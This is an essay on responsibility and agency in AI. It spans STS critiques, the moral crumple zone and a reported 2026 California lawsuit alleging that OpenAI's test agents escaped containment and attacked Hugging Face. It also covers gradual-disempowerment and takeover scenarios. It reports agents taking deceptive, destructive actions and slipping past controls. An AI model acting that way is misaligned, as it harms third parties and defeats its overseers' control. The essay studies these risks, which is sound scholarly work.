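In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), the philosopher Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio directed the argument at the alignment community, which few scholars close to STS had done. They thought much of the fear of AI came from confusion over the word "autonomy". AI researchers call a program autonomous if it chooses its course of action while running, without anyone stepping in. By this definition, a share-trading program that picks at random between two equally good companies is more autonomous than one that asks its user to choose. They argued that the public, however, associates "autonomy" with human freedom and so imagines a machine with interests of its own.

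Johnson and Verdicchio also accused writers on AI risk of "sociotechnical blindness", or leaving out the people whose decisions produce an AI system. Their main example was Omohundro's chess robot, which kills to avoid being switched off. They argued that to kill anyone, the robot would need sensors to detect people, an arm or a gun, and instructions for using them, and that somebody would have to supply all of these. A Roomba robot vacuum takes an unpredictable path across the floor, but we can be sure it won't fly, because it wasn't built to.

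The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap". He imagined a robot dog that learns to save its battery by galloping, then runs into a small child. He thought nobody could justly be blamed, because nobody could have foreseen the collision. Johnson and Verdicchio answered him in a similar way, arguing that designers who let a robot gallop should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles.

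Johnson and Verdicchio's view of responsibility has lasted better than their view of machines. A Roomba's hardware limits it to a few actions, but a model that can write and run code can do almost anything a computer can do, and nobody has to foresee each use. They reassured readers that a Microsoft chatbot that had picked up racial slurs on Twitter had not learned to use online banking, but an AI agent with a web browser could use it. No programmer wrote an instruction for OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but somebody decided what those agents could run and how to contain them, so who equipped the machine matters more now than it did in 2017.

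### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Over the Atlantic that night, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. With the readings unreliable, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode that didn't prevent stalls. (A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.) The captain was on his rest break, and the less experienced of the two co-pilots had the controls. He pulled the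 nose up, and the plane climbed, lost speed and stalled.

A stall warning sounded, but the crew seem never to have understood that the plane was stalling. The measured speed then fell so low that the computers treated the data as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the right response, the warning started again. The two control sticks weren't linked, so his colleague couldn't feel that he was mostly still pulling back. The captain returned but didn't identify the problem in time. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

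Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then gave them control when flying was hardest. The official investigators discussed training and cockpit design as well as the crew's actions, but much of the public discussion was about pilot error. The pilots did make serious mistakes, but Elish's argument requires only that their share of the blame was larger than their share of control.

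This happened without anyone calling the autopilot an agent. If anything, the belief that the humans in the cockpit were in charge contributed to it. Looking for the human behind the machine is therefore not enough, because the first person found may have had little power. A company could pay someone to approve hundreds of an AI agent's decisions a day and then blame that person when one goes wrong.

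### Six definitions and a licence

Timaite and Castelle looked for the origins of the problem in AI research. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent", read the most-cited works closely, and followed citations in both directions to see where each definition came from and who took it up. They then chose a small number of definitions as typical, including six from 1993 to 1997.

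To compare the six, they adapted a scheme from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, which divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers praise and blame, rights and duties, and their own idea of agency rests on these.

All six definitions include control and design. Pattie Maes, for example, defined an agent as a system that tries to fulfil goals in a complex, changing environment. In their textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig counted as an agent anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors. Only the definition by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of many interacting agents, includes anticipation or any kind of accountability. His agents could expect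 favours to be returned. None of the six definitions mentions praise, blame or rights.

More recent papers treat agency as a matter of degree. A 2023 white paper from OpenAI calls it "agenticness" and describes it as potentially helpful. Timaite and Castelle suspect that this language will help companies shift blame onto their products, or "agency washing".

Their reading clearly shows what these definitions leave out, but they picked the definitions by hand, so it can't show how common the omission is. People can also leave blame out of a definition without trying to avoid it, as zoologists do when they define a predator.

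One of the alignment papers that Timaite and Castelle discuss also counts against their suspicion that calling a model an agent helps companies escape responsibility. In 2021 Kenton and colleagues traced deception by language models to designers who had failed to specify what they wanted. Timaite and Castelle acknowledge that this places accountability on people, but object that it is no longer clear what makes the model an agent. No definition of "agent" based on goals could meet both complaints, because in their view a paper that uses one either empties the word of meaning by blaming the model's makers or helps companies escape by not blaming them.

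They propose treating agency as a licence to act, an idea they take from Anicker and colleagues. Regulators would decide what an AI system may do, under what conditions, and who answers for it, much as California did when it let driverless cars operate within limits and with insurance. They add that blaming a current model achieves little because it doesn't keep learning from what people tell it.

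This is a practical proposal, but regulators who adopted it would still have to test for goals, because a licence doesn't establish what a machine can do. California also issued its permits to companies rather than cars, so a firm holds the licence even in the best example of a licensed machine.

### Dogs, employees and companies

A dog can chase a cyclist on purpose without being responsible for it. Under the traditional common-law rule, whether the owner must pay for a bite can depend on whether the owner knew the dog was inclined to bite. Describing the dog's aims therefore doesn't excuse the owner, and may help establish the owner's fault.

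Blaming one party doesn't have to mean blaming another less. A delivery driver who injures someone at work is fully an agent, yet the employer usually has to pay. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite legal scholarship that would extend this kind of liability to AI. They also mention an experiment suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for another human to hold accountable.

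Companies are a harder case because they pursue goals, and holding them legally responsible does protect some of the people behind them, since shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. But that protection comes from laws that make the company a legal person, not from its having goals. A criminal gang has goals too, and its members get no limited liability. STS scholars therefore have good reason to oppose legal personhood for AI systems whatever they think about machine goals, especially since a system with no money couldn't compensate its victims.

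Fenoglio (2026) gives a philosophical version of the objection in *Asymmetric Communication*, arguing that only people can make commitments, judge whether an answer is correct and bear responsibility for using it. On this view, a language model takes no part in these practices, however capable it becomes, so responsibility can't pass to it. Fenoglio concludes that worries about machine agency should become questions about how people deploy the machines. But the argument also supports separating agency from responsibility. If responsibility stays with people however capable a model becomes, finding that the model pursues goals can't take it away from them, and we can ask about those goals without excusing the model's makers.

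Alignment theory doesn't excuse developers, and alignment researchers mostly do blame them. Wiener's warning was about the purpose people put into a machine, and both kinds of failure Yudkowsky describes are mistakes by its builders. The word "misalignment" implies that somebody meant the system to do something else. However, nobody seems to have counted how often alignment papers assign blame, and "the designers" is vaguer than a named company or executive.

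### California against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The case is a useful test of whether calling a machine an agent hides who is responsible, because the state has a strong incentive to avoid language that would help the company.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the cyberattack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Yet it describes OpenAI's systems as autonomous agents that coordinated their actions and launched the attack, and in the next sentence calls it "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". The state's lawyers evidently saw no conflict between calling the systems agents and attributing the attack to OpenAI.

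Their argument also depends on how the agents behave. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI knew that its models often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions to complete their assigned tasks", but it left out safeguards that it uses in its public products, tested the models in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The company has also admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the models had no tendency to get around obstacles, the attack would have been much harder to foresee and the case against OpenAI would be weaker.

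The complaint also says that the models don't behave predictably. This is consistent with the claim that the attack was foreseeable. Someone who leaves a gate open can foresee that an aggressive dog may bite a passer-by without knowing whom it will bite or when.

Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance. The state is seeking a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people lost, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. Attorney General Rob Bonta told a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," as quoted by Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*. The same news report calls the attackers "rogue OpenAI agents", which is the kind of language that worries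 STS scholars.

Florida had sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT users. The state's Department of Legal Affairs calls ChatGPT a "tool" that feigns compassion, and wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Both states blamed the company, although the other state wrote about agents rather than a tool.

These are allegations, and two lawsuits can't show how the public or the courts will assign blame. A prosecutor also has more reason than a company's press office to draw attention to the makers. But California's complaint shows that someone can describe machines as agents and use that description against the firm that built them.

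In a statement quoted by Smalley, OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and published a technical report, and that the suit seemed to single it out for a challenge every major AI lab had identified. It didn't blame its agents. This defence should be familiar to STS scholars, because when every company has a problem, it can start to seem that nobody chose it. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, gives the defence some support, noting testimony to Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But an accident is easier to foresee if the weakness was widely known.

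Denying that a machine has aims can excuse its maker too. Suppose OpenAI had always described its models as text predictors that want nothing, and had tested only whether their answers were accurate. After the attack, it could have said that nobody had reason to expect one. Deborah Johnson and Verdicchio would still have held OpenAI responsible, but their confidence that a machine stays within the limits its designers set would have helped the company's defence.

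The complaint instead draws on OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. This gives companies an incentive not to look for dangerous behaviour, because those that test for it and publish the results give prosecutors evidence of what they knew, while those that never test can plead ignorance. Courts or legislators could remove that incentive by holding companies responsible for dangers that competent testing would have found. They would then have to define competent testing, which for an AI agent would have to include checking what it does when it meets an obstacle.

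## What did alignment researchers miss?

California's complaint against OpenAI accuses the company of leaving out safeguards and putting people at risk. The early alignment papers contain very little about how companies behave or whom they put at risk. Omohundro's chess robot has no manufacturer, competitors or regulator. Leaving them out made the logic easier to follow, but it also removed most of what determines whether anyone will build such a robot, what they will use it for and who could stop them.

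### A machine without a company

AI systems would still harm people if alignment researchers succeeded completely and every system did exactly what its owner wanted. A landlord's system would work out the highest rent each tenant could pay, and a dictator's would find dissidents faster than any police force. A theory about machines with the wrong goals can't explain this harm, because it comes from what the owners want and how much power they have over other people.

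Companies and governments also affect the danger that the early papers did describe. A good alignment method won't reduce that danger if nobody has time to apply it. Whether a developer spends another three months testing a model depends partly on how close its rivals are, what its investors expect and whether a regulator can fine it.

Some critics object to the picture of AI as a large autonomous system that outperforms people. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) argues that this picture tends to concentrate power and decisions in "an engineering elite", and that AI should help people create and cooperate instead. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that the word "alignment" assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the challenge is technical rather than political. He also argues that when executives call such AI inevitable, they hide the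 investments and decisions that make it more likely. O'Sullivan treats the danger as theoretical, which is harder to maintain since the attack on Hugging Face, but his point about hidden decisions doesn't depend on the danger being theoretical.

Most of the early literature was about a single powerful system, but there were exceptions. Bostrom's 2002 catalogue of existential risks included one in which evolutionary competition slowly wears away what people value, and he later helped to model AI developers who cut back on safety to win a race.

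### Whose values?

Early alignment papers often treated "human values" as if people agreed on them. Yudkowsky did address disagreement in 2004, when he proposed that a machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. His proposal assumes that people's wishes would largely converge, and it gives them no vote in the meantime.

Later researchers mostly tried to learn values from people's behaviour, for example by asking them to choose between two answers from a model. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) observe that this approach "sidesteps" the question of which values are at stake in a particular setting, because the designer only has to build a system that can learn any preference. This criticism came partly from inside the alignment community, since Gilbert was then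 at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the community's main academic centres.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, measured how common the omission is. They closely read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024, drawn from work that cited four influential papers. Of the 94, 79% didn't define or describe what they meant by values, and 91% didn't refer to any specific group whose values the model should follow. In 82%, preferences stood in for values, though the two can differ a great deal. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers about a cancer diagnosis may value brevity, but may also be tired or frightened.

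The percentages are rough. The two people who read each paper disagreed about a quarter of the time on whether it defined values. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), they scored only 0.22 on that question and 0.30 on whether the paper specified whose values it meant. Such scores tend to be low when most of the answers are the same, so the readers were more consistent than the scores suggest. The four starting papers are also all about training models on human preferences, so a search that began with them was bound to find many papers about preferences.

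The finding about whose values are meant is harder to explain away, because a paper about preferences can easily say whose they are. One of the four, OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, says that its method aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly the company's hired labellers and researchers.

Another OpenAI paper in the sample gives a reason for putting the question off. It assumes that researchers can make a superhuman model safe enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling hard questions about human values. This is reasonable for extinction, which nearly everyone's values rule out. It helps much less in deciding what a model should tell a teenager about abortion, and a company that puts off the question long enough will end up answering it by default.

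### Two corrections from inside

Some alignment researchers began to look beyond individual machines. In *What failure looks like*, published in March 2019, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, wrote that he expected failure to be more gradual than a malicious AI system suddenly seizing power.

Christiano starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than it can tell whether it has prevented crime. It could use powerful AI to reduce complaints by hiding its failures and making people feel safe. Corporations could likewise raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People would try to improve the measures, but that work would eventually become too complicated for them, and they would hand it over to AI too. Many people would be getting richer, and there might be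 no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

Christiano's argument is close to Ellul's claim that measurement takes decisions away from people. But Ellul thought the method that measured best really was the most efficient, while Christiano thought the measure would diverge from what people cared about.

The second half of Christiano's post returns to machines with goals. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system whose goal is influence will perform well because that is how it gains more. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. If they became common, he feared that many would fail or turn against people at the same time, perhaps during a war or natural disaster.

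Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, moved further from focusing on a single machine in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). An agent-agnostic process runs in much the same way whoever carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

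In Critch's main story, the "production web", companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with each other, faster than any bank or regulator can follow. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they have done harm. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. In a second version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in a third the banks automate too, but the same competitive pressure leads to the same ending.

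If each company's AI really served its shareholders, they wouldn't have to allow this. They could take their profits and still insist on drinkable water. Critch argues that the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training that only loosely match what anyone intended, which is the old alignment problem repeated in every company. His process therefore depends more on the agents than its name suggests, although he is right that repairing one company's AI wouldn't be enough.

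Critch proposed both giving AI systems better goals and reducing the competition between those who use them. He also complained that people in the humanities and social sciences were doing most of the work on such processes, while the technical researchers who worried about extinction largely ignored them. Gilbert, the critic of AI safety's approach to values, had helped him with the idea.

### Gradual disempowerment

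*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. It says that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well mainly because they need people to function. Voting and shopping help, but this dependence matters more, and the paper says people underrate it because they have never seen what happens without it.

In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP, and wages and other payments for labour for about 60%. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by doing work that companies need. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and ordinary customers have less influence over what companies make. Output could still grow quickly, with a growing share of it going to data centres and other things that AI systems use. At worst, people could no longer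 afford land, energy or food.

States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives governments a reason to educate people and listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them. A government with automated police and soldiers would also no longer have to worry that its forces might refuse to fire on a crowd.

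The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. Ideas that AI systems pass to one another would not depend on people in this way. Kulveit and colleagues cite an early and mostly harmless case, "Sydney", the moody personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

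Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, for example, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. All of this could happen without an AI system disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

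The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related danger, "accumulative" risk, which she contrasts with "decisive" risk, where one abrupt event does the damage. In her scenario, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights each weaken society a little, until a shock it could once have survived brings it down. The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a final shock, because institutions may keep working smoothly after they have stopped serving people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups both ideas under gradual loss of control, and predicts that society would have to manage much of the risk after AI is in use, for instance by ensuring people can still meet their basic needs.

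Some in the alignment community welcomed the correction. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that he had been trying to make a similar argument for some time with little success, and knew of no good solution. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the paper a useful lens on competition and social structure.

### Winner's list again

Several alignment researchers' scenarios resemble reverse adaptation, Winner's account of organisations that change their purposes to suit their means. Winner's large systems control their markets, and Critch's automated companies trade with each other until they need nothing from outside. Winner's systems also capture the bodies that regulate them. Christiano expects AI-run corporations to do this too, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of influence over politicians and public opinion. Finally,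 Winner's systems create the needs they serve. Kulveit and colleagues imagine entertainment and companions that exploit human weaknesses, and in the fastest of Critch's stories, automated organisations plant favourable news and give away houses to keep the public on their side.

Winner's other two patterns fit the alignment accounts less well. NASA looked for a new mission because it had achieved the old one, but in these accounts nobody finishes the original task. The system instead keeps improving a measure that has replaced the task, as when reducing complaints replaces making streets safer. The nearest match is the state in Kulveit and colleagues' worst case, which comes to serve its own survival.

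The systems Winner describes also discover or create crises that justify their growth, whereas the police Christiano describes hide bad news. O'Sullivan sees the crisis pattern in AI companies, which he says warn of extinction to seem indispensable and attract capital. The alignment accounts make little use of this possibility, though such warnings can benefit a company whether or not they are true.

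Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues also differ from Winner in their explanations. They rely heavily on competition, which eliminates whoever holds back, much as in Dafoe's theory. Many of Winner's best examples, such as NASA, the Army Corps of Engineers and the power companies, faced little competition. He thought these organizations sought control because complex systems need stable surroundings. If he is right, reducing competition among AI companies would not be enough, because a single national AI project could also seek control.

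Kulveit and colleagues add an account of what happens when organisations no longer need people. Winner assumed that the systems he described were full of people, who could at least strike, leak documents or refuse an order.

None of the three works cites Winner or Ellul. Christiano's post has hardly any references, though it says none of its concerns are new. Critch cites sociologists on social fields, Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, and Todd La Porte's studies of organisations that rarely have accidents. La Porte had also edited a 1975 book with a chapter by Winner. Kulveit and colleagues cite McLuhan, the sociologist Anthony Giddens and Dafoe's article on determinism, and call for help from sociologists and anthropologists. By 2025 alignment researchers were reading some social science, but they had reconstructed much of Winner's argument without using his work.

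There was also some contact in the other direction. Siddarth and colleagues, including the AI critic Kate Crawford, thank both Critch and Dafoe in their acknowledgements.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the gradual scenarios are still technologically determinist. He finds that all the feedback in Kasirzadeh's account and that of Kulveit and colleagues makes matters worse. Job losses weaken workers, which weakens democracy, which makes further automation easier. Neither account includes anything that counteracts this process, and in particular nobody organises to stop it.

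Jedlička argues that history makes such passivity unlikely. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI include hunger strikers, people who try to corrupt training data, and the Writers Guild of America, whose 2023 strike sought rules on the use of AI. He also expects countries to differ, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. People may react so strongly to the expectation of superintelligence that they redirect or stop its development before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

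Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to undermine regulation and taxes on AI, and automated security forces to prevent revolution. They also say that people can still intervene, so they are giving a warning rather than claiming that only one future is possible. Jedlička cites Winner for the view that technology develops more or less autonomously, though Winner himself doubted that technology follows its own logic.

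The historical examples are also weaker than they look. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The writers won limits on AI by withholding work that the studios still needed, but Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of leverage. Resistance would therefore have to succeed while employers and governments still depend on people.

Jedlička is right that the scenarios need an account of that early period. California's suit against OpenAI shows that a government can push back after one serious incident, and anyone who forecasts permanent, worldwide disempowerment has to explain why thousands of such responses would all fail. Critch's reason is that countries with strict rules will relax them or fall behind. But strict countries don't always relax their rules, and neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how often they would.

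### AI as normal technology

The best current version of the social-science position is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *Prospect* contrasts it with the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to become superhuman soon and warns that its goals may be unknowable.

Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity as a "normal" technology, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last is usually the slowest. Factories had access to electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign buildings and routines arranged around a central steam engine. Hospitals and banks have further reasons to be slow, since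 mistakes there have serious consequences and regulators want evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, and with it the idea of AI as an agent that decides its own future. The history of electric motors supports their case against determinism but not their case against AI agency, because motors don't look for ways around safety checks.

In their view, AI will affect the world only as fast as people and organisations change, however quickly the methods improve. They are sceptical of forecasts of superintelligence. They think benchmarks overstate how useful AI is in practice, because it is easier to test whether a model can pass a bar exam than whether it can do a lawyer's job. They recommend making society more resilient, so that it can absorb failures and misuse that nobody predicted.

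If they are right, people will lose influence more slowly than "Gradual Disempowerment" warns, because that loss depends on companies and governments replacing people throughout the economy. Every hospital that insists on keeping human doctors delays it. Competition might push hospitals to replace them anyway, but hospitals don't compete as fiercely as software companies do.

Slow adoption gives much less protection against a machine that pursues the wrong goal. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had adopted them. Alignment researchers can also reply that AI companies matter most for AI progress and have little reason to delay adopting new models. They can use a model as soon as they have trained it, and if it helps them build the next one, progress speeds up.

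Outside evaluators have begun to look into this. In May 2026 METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research. METR also found the report's survey of how staff used the models to be weak evidence, partly because the survey was small and such surveys are hard to calibrate.

METR has since studied the question at the same company, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

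Even a large acceleration at one company wouldn't settle the argument. Research requires judgement as well as technical skill, and if models remain poor at choosing what to investigate, people will still limit how fast research can go. But any lasting acceleration would matter for the institutions that are supposed to slow progress down. If progress became twice as fast, a regulator who takes two years to write a rule would finish after what used to be four years of progress.
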